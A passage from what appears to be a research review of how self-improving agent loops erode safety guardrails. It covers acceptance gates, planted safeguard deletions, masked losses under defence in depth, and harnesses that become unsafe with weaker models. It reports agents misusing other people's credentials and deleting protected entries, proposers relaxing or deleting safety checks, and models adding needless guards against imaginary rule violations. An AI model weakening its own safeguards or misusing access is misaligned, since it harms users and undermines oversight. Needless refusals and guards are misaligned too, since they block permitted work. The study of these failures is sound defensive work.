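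The proposer rarely deleted a safeguard outright and more often rewrote it to apply in fewer cases. For example, one rewrite told the agent to check the account after login only if the note's owner was "uncertain or not clearly you". With the original check as the only safeguard, the agent misused credentials in 38% of 30 test runs, compared with 63% with the rewritten check. The rewritten check missed mistakes the agent had not noticed, because the agent used it only when it already suspected a problem.

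So and colleagues repeated this comparison for the weakened safeguards in the final harnesses. When each safeguard ran alone, the rewritten versions let through 19 more harmful runs in every 100 than the originals did (95% interval: 8 to 31). The figure rises to 33 in every 100 if it includes cases in which the researchers could find no remaining rule to test. The complete harnesses were safer than these figures suggest, because other safeguards usually remained.

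The loops accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. On fresh tasks, the ten edits raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the 32 safety-text edits that the gates rejected. From this, So and colleagues conclude that selection also affects the wording of safeguards, favouring wordings that reduce task success less.

However, 22 of the 32 rejected edits also relaxed a check, almost the same proportion. The gates chose edits that helped the agent succeed, but they do not seem to have favoured relaxed checks as such. Relaxations were common among the accepted edits because they were common among the proposals. In the Price equation, this would put most of the loss in the edit term rather than the selection term, although ten accepted edits are too few to separate the two reliably.

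The proposals themselves depended on the proposer's instructions. So and colleagues compared several kinds of proposer and used an automated judge to flag edits that weakened a safeguard:

| Proposer's job | Flagged proposals |
|---|---|
| Add tips to the prompt | 0 of 40 |
| Rewrite a whole piece of text | 8 of 50 |
| Consolidate existing text | 11 of 50 |
| Make the harness cheaper | 12 of 50 |

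These counts are rough. The researchers read three flagged proposals of each kind and confirmed all three of the cost-cutting proposals, two of the consolidations and one of the whole rewrites.

### Three runs of GEPA

In the three GEPA runs mentioned earlier, So and colleagues also used AppWorld but did not ask for a cheaper harness. They let GEPA edit four pieces of text: the header above the notes, the template for each note, the credential rules and a list of task tips. GEPA made 181 valid proposals and kept 33 of them.

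Forty-five proposals rewrote the credential rules. The automated judge flagged 17 of these, but when the researchers read them, they found that only two relaxed a check and 13 replaced a rule with a stricter one. GEPA kept neither relaxation, and all three final harnesses contained the original rules word for word.

In two of those harnesses, though, GEPA had turned the note template into an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. One version read "Use these exact credentials to authenticate", followed by the names of the app and the note's owner. When a note held someone else's password, this instruction conflicted with the credential rules. The safety rules themselves were unchanged, so a reviewer who checked only those rules for edits would have missed the conflict. DeepSeek still misused no credentials, but the weaker model Qwen3-30B misused them in 2 of 40 runs with one harness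 and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 runs with the starting harness.

The template may not explain all of this harm. GEPA had also added about 3,000 characters of efficiency tips to one of the two harnesses, and the researchers did not test the changes separately. Of the 20 tasks, the misuse occurred on only two with one harness and three with the other, and So and colleagues treat the runs as a case study. The edits also brought little lasting benefit, as the final harnesses solved between 35% and 45% of fresh tasks, compared with 40% for the starting harness.

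### Validation code lost during revision

Language models can also remove protections when they repeatedly revise ordinary software. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 small programs with security checks, half in Python and half in Java. A model revised each program ten times in a row, in response to requests for new features, more speed or better security, or vaguer requests for improvement.

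In the first experiment, GPT-4o produced 96 such chains of revisions. According to a static analyser, a tool that scans code for known dangerous patterns, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. The share was 52.8% when the requests were for features and 28.6% even when they were for better security. In a larger experiment with three other models and 288 chains, which counted only serious vulnerabilities, 4.2% to 10.5% of chains got worse, depending on the model.

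A static analyser can miss a deleted check if the remaining code matches no known dangerous pattern. For example, when asked to simplify one program, the model removed a function called `validate_user_input`. User input then reached the database queries without separate validation, but the analyser gave no new warnings because the queries were still in a form it classified as safe.

To find such hidden losses, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 review programs before and after GPT-5-Nano had revised them under various acceptance rules:

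| Rule for accepting a revision | Chains with more hidden security problems |
|---|---|
| Accept every revision | 12.5% |
| The analyser finds nothing new | 20.8% |
| All tests pass | 22.9% |
| Tests pass and the analyser finds nothing new | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS method | 2.1% |

Of these rules, accepting a revision whenever the tests pass is the closest to capability-only selection, and it had the highest rate of hidden losses. But the rates of 12.5%, 20.8% and 22.9% are only 12, 20 and 22 chains out of 96, so the differences could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and then attempt larger changes. Their data provide little support for this, because the model added and deleted about 71,000 lines in total with the analyser's rule and 72,000 with no rule.

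The fall to 2.1% is much clearer, although it still depends on one model's reviews. The full method identifies security checks in the code before each revision and rejects revisions that remove the most important ones. This protection reduced the share of requested revisions that the model completed to 77%, from 100% when every revision was accepted.

### How often proposers weaken guardrails

Developers train current models to respect safety rules, so a well-aligned proposer might leave guardrails alone or even strengthen them. The results of So and colleagues partly support this. Their proposers rarely deleted a safeguard. In the comparison of proposers, they never weakened the line naming each note's owner, and in the GEPA runs they tightened the credential rules more often than they relaxed them.

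Proposers sometimes add unnecessary guardrails. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models records of a board game in which every move was legal. When the records contained a harmless repeated position, the models switched on a guard against an imaginary rule violation in 15 of 60 runs, 11 of them with GLM-5.1. The models never did this when the moves had no pattern. The researchers had told the models to fix failing games, so adding a guard looked like progress. Removing one can look like progress when the failures are unfinished tasks.

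A well-intentioned proposer can also weaken a guardrail if it cannot tell why the guardrail matters. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave personal-assistant agents ordinary tasks that encouraged efficiency, completeness or consistency, and let them update their own instructions, memory or tools. The agents received feedback on task completion but not on safety. Some updates later led to unsafe behaviour, such as acting with weaker authorisation or confirmation, that agents without the updates avoided.

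Das and colleagues searched for such failures and revised the tasks as they went, so their results show that ordinary pressure can be enough to cause them, but not how often it does. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found unsafe saved skills in all 21 combinations of agent and improvement method they tested, but they had first exposed the agents to malicious tasks.

Even a low rate of edits that weaken safeguards can matter in a long lineage. In the eight cost-cutting loops with ordinary success-based gates, 7.8% of generations accepted such an edit. If that rate stayed constant and generations were independent, the chance of at least one would be 48% after eight generations and 91% after 30. The proposals that only added tips suggest that a different proposer could have a much lower rate.

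Nobody can yet reliably estimate the rate for deployed optimisers. So and colleagues say they designed their experiments to show how gates respond to pressure, not to estimate this rate. An estimate would require a representative sample of the edits that deployed loops propose and accept, and a list of the guardrails each agent started with. None of these studies had such a sample.

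## How acceptance tests let weakened guardrails through

An edit that weakens a guardrail enters the agent's lineage only if it passes the acceptance gate. Shah and Kathrotia compare what existing systems check before keeping an edit, which is mostly success on test tasks, overfitting, token cost and whether the new code runs. Under such gates, an agent can lose a guardrail by chance or because it solves more tasks without it. In October 2026, So and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two cases. They planted the harmful edits themselves so that the results depended on the gate and not on the system proposing edits.

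### Greedy, split-half and paired gates

The experiment's main gates run a variant and its parent on the same batch of tasks. A greedy gate accepts the variant if it solves more tasks than its parent. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this rule as near-universal in self-improving agents.

A split-half gate applies a simplified form of the Self-Harness rule, under which a variant must do no worse on either half of the batch and better on at least one. It omits the repeat runs that Zhang and colleagues use when results vary, so its results don't carry over directly to Self-Harness.

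A paired gate adds a significance test, here the exact McNemar test, which ignores tasks that the variant and parent both solve or both fail. A task that only the variant solves is a win, and a task that only the parent solves is a loss. If the edit has no effect, wins and losses are equally likely. The gate accepts the variant if the probability of getting at least that many wins by chance would then be less than 5%. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight wins and no losses, which passes, and five wins and three losses, which does not. The probabilities are 0.4% and 36%, respectively. The smallest record that passes is five wins and no losses, at 3.1%.

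The rewritten path check from the previous section, which opened the whole file system, raised the score from 20 tasks to 21, with one win and no losses. The greedy and split-half gates accepted the change, but the paired gate rejected it. If five tasks in the batch had needed the shared data folder, all three gates would have accepted it.

An edit that changes nothing passes the greedy gate with probability (1 − π)/2, where π is the chance of a tie. It passes the split-half gate with probability (1 + 2π′ − 3π′²)/4, where π′ is the chance of a tie on one half. This second probability is never more than a third. When So and colleagues replayed pairs of identical AppWorld harnesses, the greedy gate accepted 40% of them, the split-half gate 32% and the paired gate 1.3%. Splitting the batch therefore prevents only a small share of chance acceptances.

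### The size of a gain relative to the noise

Let g be the variant's true average gain per task and n the number of tasks in the batch. On a single task, the difference between variant and parent is −1, 0 or +1, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The measured average gain varies around g with a standard error of σ/√n, so

z = g√n/σ

is the true gain counted in standard errors. If the measured gain follows a normal distribution, it is positive with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This is roughly the chance that a greedy gate accepts the edit. A paired test at the 5% level requires a measured gain of at least 1.645 standard errors, so its chance is about Φ(z − 1.645).

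Suppose an edit removes a confirmation step. The variant then succeeds where its parent fails on 18% of tasks, and fails where its parent succeeds on 8%. The mean gain per task is g = 0.10, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.5.

| Tasks in the batch | z | Greedy gate accepts | Paired gate accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 120 | 2.19 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

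These figures are normal approximations. In practice both gates accept somewhat less often, because the greedy gate rejects ties and the exact test is stricter than its nominal 5% on small batches.

If g is zero, the formulas give 0.5 and 0.05 whatever the batch size, which is drift. When z is large, the deletion passes because it improves the score, which So and colleagues call selection. They put the boundary between drift and selection at z = 1.645.

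### Planting the deletions

One of the two test environments is AppWorld, with the previous section's four written safeguards against using another person's login. A run counts as harmful if the agent uses someone else's access for anything beyond logging in, or changes that person's account.

The other environment, OpsSim, is a simulated operations service in which the agent receives tickets to clear out old cache entries or locks. Some tickets contain a trap. The notes suggest a wildcard, a pattern that matches many entries at once, and it also matches an entry that another service is using. In other tickets the notes suggest administrator rights, with which a wildcard would also remove a lock held by a running program. The harness has four written safeguards:

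- Touch only entries within the ticket's scope.
- Ask the owner before deleting.
- Use administrator rights only after a permission error, and only on a specific path.
- Do a dry run before any wildcard deletion.

A run succeeds if the agent deletes every requested entry, and it is harmful if the agent deletes a protected one. A run can succeed and still be harmful, so harm alone does not lower the score. Fixed rules, not a language model judge, detect harm in both environments.

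Before running any loops, So and colleagues measured how often the agent did harm with each of the 16 possible combinations of safeguards. They call a harness protected if the agent does harm in at most 5% of runs on trap tasks. Of their 411 loops, 393 contained planted deletions, 78 in AppWorld and 315 in OpsSim. In each generation they deleted one of the remaining safeguards at random, and the gate compared the resulting harness with its parent on a fresh batch of tasks. Most loops ran for eight generations with 40 tasks per batch, about four of which contained a trap. Software engineers use a similar method, mutation testing, which breaks a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail.

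### Deletions that pass by luck

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, the AppWorld safeguards had little effect on task success. z lay between about −1.1 and 1.1 for every possible deletion, so these loops show mostly drift.

| Gate | Proposed deletions accepted | Loops that ended unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 48% | 5 of 6 |
| Split-half | 44% | 2 of 6 |
| Paired | 4% | 0 of 6 |

Rejecting an edit gives no lasting protection when the same edit can be proposed again and tested on a more favourable batch. Four of the greedy loops ended with no safeguards. In one of them, the gate rejected the deletion of the general credential rule in the first generation but accepted it in the second. It then accepted the loss of the matching rule and the account check. It rejected the deletion of the owner's name once and accepted it a generation later. After six generations, no safeguards were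 left.

The greedy loops weakened the guardrails without improving task success. Their final harnesses solved 35.8% of fresh tasks without traps, compared with 40% for the starting harness. The gates also differed with other models. Four of six greedy loops ended unprotected with GPT-6 Luna as the agent, and five of six with Qwen3-30B. No paired loop ended unprotected with either model.

Luck doesn't explain every acceptance. The greedy gate accepted 15 of the 24 deletions that left the harness protected (63%), whereas an edit with no effect would have passed 36% of the time. These deletions came with a small average gain of 4.8 percentage points on the test batches.

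Other researchers have found that greedy gates accept many edits that don't help in ordinary prompt optimisation, where no guardrail is involved. ZayxShawn had a separate language model revise the prompts of small Qwen models, using 40 tasks per test in a setting where no large improvement was available. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help on fresh tasks. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, tested larger models on question answering and programming. On average, 45.6% of the updates their greedy gate accepted made the agent worse.

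Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, explain why a loop's own records hide declines in performance. The loop selects variants with high scores, so it tends to keep those that won by luck, whose scores overstate their ability. In their greedy loops with 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also show that if every proposed edit is slightly harmful and each generation uses fresh test items, performance falls steadily while every accepted edit appears to be a gain. They compare this with the spread of nearly neutral mutations in population genetics.

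A paired gate only slows drift. Each generation brings another chance of a false acceptance, and nothing restores the guardrails already lost. Using the acceptance rates from their AppWorld simulations, So and colleagues project that a paired loop has a 0.3% chance of being unprotected after 8 generations, 19% after 64 and 77% after 200. The projection assumes that a deletion is planted in every generation and that the pool of tasks never changes.

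### The price of a stricter gate

Paired gates are much better at stopping drift, but not every loop uses one because they also reject real improvements. In a replay by So and colleagues of an edit that truly raised success by 7.5 points, the greedy gate accepted the edit in 96% of batches and the paired gate in 8%. Relaxing the test from the 5% to the 20% level raised the paired gate's acceptance rate to 54%, but it also accepted 17% of the deletions that left the harness protected, up from 4%.

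Studies disagree about how much stricter acceptance tests reduce performance over a whole run. Hu and Tang found that paired tests lowered final accuracy on TREC, a question-classification task, by 7.4 points with the smaller of two models and 12.3 points with the larger. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that safeguards in the selection step cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that agents using the SAGE gate finished with the highest score in all 20 of their combinations of model and benchmark. ZayxShawn's gate matched the greedy gate when one large improvement was available, and kept 14 of the 18 points from a smaller one. Strict tests reduce final performance most when progress comes in small steps, because large gains still pass.

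Gao and colleagues reduce this drawback with a gate, TRUST, that requires evidence that an update loses less than a set tolerance, ε, rather than evidence that it gains. TRUST accepted far fewer harmful updates than the greedy gate (2.8% of acceptances) and reached higher final scores than the other statistical gates they tried.

Under a test that tolerates a small loss of success, deleting a guardrail that has no effect on success is an acceptable update. Gao and colleagues did not test this case. In a simple paired test with a tolerance of five points and σ = 0.5, the deletion would pass with probability Φ(0.05√n/0.5 − 1.645), where n is the number of tasks. That is about 16% with 40 tasks and 64% with 400, compared with 5% for a test that demands a gain. TRUST accumulates its evidence differently, so these are not its actual rates, but it should also pass such a deletion more often as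 the evidence grows.

### When removing a guardrail solves more tasks

In OpsSim, how much the safeguards reduced task success depended on how many steps the agent could take. Asking the owner and doing a dry run each use a step. With a limit of three steps, DeepSeek solved 30% of the tasks without traps when it had all four safeguards, and 100% when it had none. With four steps, the safeguards did not reduce its success rate on these tasks in the preliminary measurements.

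The significance test gave little protection under the three-step limit, because the gains from deleting safeguards were real. For DeepSeek, Luna and a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asking the owner was the only safeguard that was enough on its own. The paired gate accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete this safeguard. Of the six paired loops for each model, four ended unprotected with DeepSeek, three with Luna and all six with Sol.

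So and colleagues also pooled the paired gate's decisions across both environments and several models. The gate accepted 9 of 292 deletions with z below 1.645, and 46 of 92 with z above it. By its own standard, the gate was working well. It rejected nearly all the deletions that had no clear benefit and accepted many whose benefit came from dropping a safeguard.

An engineer who learned that four safety rules blocked 70% of ordinary tickets would also want to change something. The obvious repair is to allow a fourth step, which let the agent keep all its safeguards and solve every task that contained no trap. The deletions also raised success to 100%, so a score that counts only solved tasks would rank the two repairs equally. The experiment submitted only deletions to the gate.

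SAGE can count a broken task more heavily than a newly solved one, and it can cap the share of previously solved tasks that an edit may break. Both measures protect existing abilities. However, removing a confirmation step may solve new tasks without breaking any, and then neither measure affects the edit. ZayxShawn points out that a gate cannot certify an improvement that its test tasks do not reveal. For the same reason, it cannot detect a loss that they do not reveal.

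### Why larger batches remove cheaper guardrails

Next, So and colleagues varied how much a single safeguard reduced task success. They used the four-step version of OpsSim, in which the safeguards do not otherwise reduce it, and made the owner fail to answer on some tickets. An agent that waited for permission could not complete those tickets. The table shows how many of six paired loops ended unprotected. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

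| Share of tasks lost by asking the owner | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 of 6 | – |
| 0.03 | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.08 | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.15 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| 0.32 | – | 4 of 6 | – |

When the owner stayed silent on about 15% of tickets, all six harnesses stayed protected in the loops with 20 tasks per batch, and all six lost their protection in the loops with 40. Deleting the rule produced wins and essentially no losses, so the deletion needed five wins to pass the coin-toss test. A batch of 20 has only about three tickets on which the owner stays silent, which is too few to reach five wins, while a batch of 40 has about six.

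Developers normally use larger batches to avoid mistakes. A larger batch measures success more accurately, but it does not measure the loss of a safeguard. With more data, the test can detect smaller gains, including the gain from removing a guardrail that lowers success only slightly. Under the normal approximation, the gain that a paired test accepts half the time is 1.645σ/√n. With σ = 0.5, that is 18 points for 20 tasks, 13 for 40 and 7.5 for 120. With unlimited data, the gate would accept the removal of every guardrail that lowered success at all.

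Larger batches have the opposite effect on guardrails that help the agent, making their removal less likely. If removing one lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, with σ again at 0.5, a greedy gate accepts the removal with probability 0.19 on a batch of 20 and 0.01 on a batch of 120. In terms of the Price equation, better measurement makes selection follow the true relation between guardrails and success more closely.

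The greedy loops did no better with small batches or with safeguards that reduced task success only slightly. With 40 tasks, between three and five of six ended unprotected at every reduction in the table, including zero. A paired test on a small batch protected the safeguards better, but only by rejecting almost every change, including improvements as large as those reductions.

Published loops use enough tasks for this to matter. Zhang and colleagues evaluated Self-Harness on 64, 100 and 180 tasks in their three benchmarks, with two attempts per task. Their rule includes no significance test, but if σ were again 0.5, a test at these sizes could detect gains of 6 to 10 points. GEPA, by contrast, first compares a new prompt with its parent on four tasks, too few to detect small differences, and So and colleagues place its runs in the drift regime.

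The 120-task result is weaker than it looks because OpsSim had only 60 ordinary tasks available to these loops. The larger batches therefore contained repeats, and the test counted each repeat as new evidence. If it had counted each distinct task once, four of the ten accepted deletions would have failed the test. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks does not have this problem, but it used only six loops per condition. A simulation run beforehand predicted that about two of the six 20-task loops would lose protection, so the observed contrast was larger than expected.

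### How far the results carry over

Planting the deletions ensures that a safeguard's removal is proposed in every generation, which a real proposer may seldom do. A loop loses safeguards at roughly the rate of proposed deletions times the rate of acceptance. If a proposer suggested a deletion in one generation out of ten, a greedy gate with the AppWorld acceptance rate would lose a safeguard about every 21 generations, and a paired gate about every 250. The greedy gate would still lose safeguards faster, but eight generations would usually be too few to notice the difference.

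A planted edit removes a whole rule and does nothing else, while a real edit can weaken a rule and make a useful change at the same time. Such an edit can pass even a strict test, so planted deletions may understate the risk of weakened guardrails getting through.

Each environment also had only one type of harm, and So and colleagues needed cases where the agent would cause harm without its safeguards. Capable models often behaved well without them. In τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, the researchers removed the rule requiring the agent to get confirmation before changing anything, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. A gate would probably pass this deletion too, but it would cause no immediate harm with that model. Even when the agent needs its safeguards, several may guard against the same harm, so losing one has no visible effect at first. Checking for harm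 directly, or preventing the proposer from changing safety text, changes the results, as later sections discuss.

The three-step limit in OpsSim is an extreme case, since few developers would deploy safeguards that block most of the work. The experiments with a silent owner are more realistic in this respect, because their performance losses of 3% to 15% could easily go unnoticed.

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before running the corresponding tests: 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind their main claims came out as predicted. The other seven did not reverse any claim, but some weaken the details. For example, they had predicted that losses under the paired gate would rise steadily with cost, but the last increase in cost reduced them from six loops to four. At that highest cost, the gate accepted the deletion in all four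 cases where it meant removing the last protection, so the two surviving loops probably stayed safe because of the random order of proposals.

So and colleagues explained the AppWorld results as drift only after seeing them. They had first predicted selection there, and the effect did not appear in an independent sample. The batch-size results have firmer support. The researchers fixed seven predictions about batch size and the share of trap tasks before running those loops, and all seven held, though only for one model in one simulated environment.

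## Why the loss can stay hidden until something changes

An agent often has more than one guardrail against the same harm. A path check and a sandbox may both stop it from writing outside its workspace, while an instruction tells it not to try. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. If an edit removes the path check, the sandbox still blocks the write, and tests of the agent's behaviour show no new harm. But if a later edit disables the sandbox too, only the instruction is left to prevent the write.

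A masked deletion is the removal of a guardrail while another still blocks the harm. Even a gate that checks for harm then has little evidence about the removal except its effect on task success.

### Margin and the harm lattice

So and colleagues measure the hidden loss as follows. Let T be a set of guardrails and h(T) the harm rate, the share of trap tasks on which an agent with exactly those guardrails does harm. As before, the agent is protected if h(T) ≤ τ = 0.05. A guardrail is sufficient if it protects the agent by itself. Deleting a guardrail from a protected agent is masked if the agent is still protected afterwards, and exposing if it is not. The margin is

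m(T) = min{|T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > τ}.

Here T \ T′ is the set of guardrails in T but not in T′. The margin is therefore the smallest number of further deletions that would leave the agent unprotected, and an already unprotected agent has a margin of zero.

Take the file agent with its path check, sandbox and instruction, and suppose that the harm rates are these (the numbers are invented):

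| Remaining guardrails | Harm rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Path check, sandbox, instruction | 0 | 2 |
| Path check, sandbox | 0 | 2 |
| Path check, instruction | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sandbox, instruction | 0.01 | 1 |
| Path check | 0.02 | 1 |
| Sandbox | 0.02 | 1 |
| Instruction | 0.30 | 0 |
| None | 0.60 | 0 |

Either the path check or the sandbox is enough to protect the agent, but the instruction alone is not. An agent that starts with all three guardrails is unprotected only after it loses both the path check and the sandbox, so its margin is 2. Deleting the path check reduces the margin to 1, while deleting the instruction doesn't change it. Suppose a loop deletes the path check, then the instruction, then the sandbox. The harm rate rises from 0 to 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.60. Almost all of the increase comes with the third deletion, even though the first had already halved the margin.

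A harm lattice is a table of harm rates for every subset of guardrails. It has 2ⁿ rows for n guardrails (16 for four, more than a million for 20), so researchers can measure a complete lattice only for small sets.

In AppWorld, with DeepSeek as the agent, the harm rate was 69% with none of the four written safeguards. It was 42% with only the account check, 17% with only the general rule, 0.8% with only the matching rule and zero with only the owner's name on each note. The matching rule and the owner's name were each sufficient alone, so the starting harness had a margin of 2. The account check looks weaker than it is because the harm detector also counted the account lookup that the check requires. If that lookup is not counted, the check is sufficient too and the margin is 3.

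### What four trap tasks can reveal

Suppose that a gate runs parent and variant on the same trap tasks and looks for child-only harm, meaning harm that the variant does and its parent does not. After a masked deletion the variant does harm on at most 5% of trap tasks, so child-only harm cannot be more common than that. The chance that k independent trap tasks reveal any is at most

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

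A planted-deletion batch contains about four traps, so the bound gives an audit of this size at most a 0.19 chance of detecting a masked deletion.

The measured rates were below the bound. So and colleagues classified deletions on one set of AppWorld tasks and measured child-only harm on another. The rate of harm was 0.016 for masked deletions and 0.422 for exposing ones. At these rates, four trap tasks would reveal a masked deletion about 6% of the time and an exposing one about 89% of the time. In the loops, the greedy, split-half and paired gates accepted 32 masked deletions in AppWorld. None of the 114 trap tasks in the batches behind those decisions showed child-only harm.

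More trap tasks would help only up to a point. If child-only harm is 0.008, a gate needs about 200 pairs of runs to detect it 80% of the time. A gate that rejects variants with a harm rate above 5% will pass every masked deletion, however many tasks it uses, because the variant's harm rate is below that limit. The loss would show up only if someone removed another guardrail and tested again.

### Audits that prevent harm but not the loss of margin

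So and colleagues added harm audits of two sizes to the greedy gate. The small audit rejected a variant if it showed child-only harm on any trap task in the batch. The large audit ran each variant twice on 60 fixed trap tasks and rejected it if its harm rate was above 5% or it showed any child-only harm. The last column below gives the misuse rate when the researchers later ran the final harnesses with Qwen3-30B.

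| Gate | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no audit | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, about 4 trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Paired, no audit | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With the large audit, no loop ended unprotected, but five of the six final harnesses had a margin of only 1. They also solved 44% of fresh ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the starting harness. A developer would have seen slightly better performance and no harm. The paired gate preserved more margin without measuring harm, but only because deleting these safeguards brought no clear gain in task success.

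In the first three generations of one loop with the small audit, the gate accepted proposals to delete the account check, the owner's name and the general rule. It then rejected five consecutive proposals to delete the matching rule, the only safeguard left. With the final harness, DeepSeek did harm in 2.5% of runs, well within the limit, while Qwen3-30B did harm in 57.5%.

The large audit works much better when guardrails do not overlap. One version of OpsSim had four kinds of trap, each blocked by exactly one guardrail. Greedy loops lost protection in all six cases. With the large audit, the gate rejected all 23 deletions that the greedy rule would have accepted, and every loop kept all its guardrails.

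Even without overlapping safeguards, the small audit failed in five of six loops, so masking is not the only way to hide a loss. Each deletion mattered for one kind of trap, and a batch with about four traps often contained none of that kind. When traps made up half of each batch instead of a tenth, only one loop in six ended unprotected. But in the ordinary three-step version of OpsSim, where the safeguards do overlap, batches with half traps did not expose masked deletions. The gate accepted all 17 that reached it and detected no child-only harm.

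### The same harness with a weaker model

The 27 AppWorld loops from the previous section produced 11 different harnesses. So and colleagues ran these with other models and, to separate hidden losses from visible ones, compared only the harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek. With Qwen3-30B, agents misused credentials in 30% of runs on harnesses shaped by a greedy, split-half or small-audit gate, and in 0.4% of runs on harnesses shaped by a paired gate (95% interval for the difference: 16 to 47 points). The difference was 16 points with Qwen3-8B and only 2.5 points with two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

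The results for individual harnesses, from 40 runs each, help to explain the contrast:

| Remaining safeguards | Margin with DeepSeek | Qwen3-30B | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Owner's name, general rule | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Owner's name | 1 | 22.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Matching rule | 1 | 57.5% | 5% | 0% |
| None | 0 | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Luna and Sol misused credentials in most runs without any safeguards, but one good safeguard was nearly always enough to prevent this, and it hardly mattered which. Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the owner's name. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the name and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with only the name, and in 89 of 200 without the name. Safeguards that duplicated each other for DeepSeek prevented different mistakes by Qwen3-30B.

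Qwen3-30B used up its step limit in most runs, but the same pattern of misuse appeared in the runs that ended early. Among those, misuse occurred in 40 of 57 runs without the owner's name and in none of 48 with the name and another safeguard. This suggests that the model doesn't try the passwords it finds merely as a last resort after failing with other approaches. However, it solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, which limits the practical meaning of the result because few developers would build an agent on such a weak model.

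Margin is also a rough guide to how much misuse a harness will allow when the model changes. Three of the harnesses in the table have a margin of 1, but their misuse rates with Qwen3-30B range from zero to 57.5%. Across all 11 harnesses, the rank correlation between margin and misuse was 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.94. The average harm after one randomly chosen safeguard fails, which also comes from the DeepSeek lattice, had a higher correlation with misuse, at 0.80, but measuring it takes far more runs than a test batch contains.

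Changing the tasks revealed much less than changing the model. On 20 trap tasks involving three other apps, still with DeepSeek, the protected harnesses differed by 2 points, which could be chance.

### How well harnesses carry over in general

Developers have good reason to reuse a harness with a different model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.4 raised the success rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8% without further changes. Protection can carry over too. In *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), a loop using GPT-4o-mini optimised a harness against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The same harness cut the attack success rate on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 32.1% to 0.9%. That loop selected for safety as well as usefulness, which favoured harnesses that kept their defences.

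A harness selected for safety with one model can still be unsafe with another. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan and colleagues (2026) improved a harness on Claude Haiku 4.5, rejecting any edit that increased unsafe behaviour. The two edits that passed were both meant to reduce unnecessary refusals. One told the model not to refuse on general legal grounds when a request fell outside a list of harmful categories. With GPT-5.3-Codex, 10.7% of harmful requests succeeded under the edited harness, compared with 5.3% under the harness before these edits and 1.3% with no harness. The edits could not reduce unnecessary refusals there, because GPT-5.3-Codex already refused none of the harmless requests.

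The increase could be due to chance, since the edited harness fixed 4 of the 150 test items and broke 10 compared with no harness (p = 0.18). Khan and colleagues later ran the gate on both models, and the resulting harness was about as safe as no harness on 290 new items.

Other evidence suggests that strong models depend on their harness too. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared coding agents and found that the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) found that a fixed safety harness left one model at risk and badly reduced another's usefulness. *SafeEvolve* (2026) reports that safety harnesses transfer between models, but that the gains depend on the receiving model.

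### How often the model changes

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eight Claude models retired between January and November 2026. Requests to a retired model fail, so any agent still using one has to switch. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and advises customers to test replacements well in advance. The recommended replacements are newer models, and the results for Luna and Sol suggest that hidden losses matter less when the new model is stronger.

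Sometimes the change is to a less capable model. On 12 June 2026 a US government directive led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, for every customer. The order arrived at 5:21 pm that day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch their agents to a less capable one, but they had no notice period in which to test it.

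A switch can also happen in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automated checks flag some requests, such as those about offensive cybersecurity, and an Opus model then answers in the same conversation. This is the default in several products, including the coding agent Claude Code, but developers using the API have to turn it on. Opus models are far more capable than Qwen3-30B, so the large effects in the AppWorld experiment are a poor guide to the effects of such a switch. Sending easy tasks to a small, cheap model, as some developers do, is closer to what the experiment tested.

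### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

A test can also miss a danger that takes two edits to produce if only one of them has been made. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that lets an authorised group use stored bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another stores a particular account. Each update is harmless without the other, but together they let Bob use that account.

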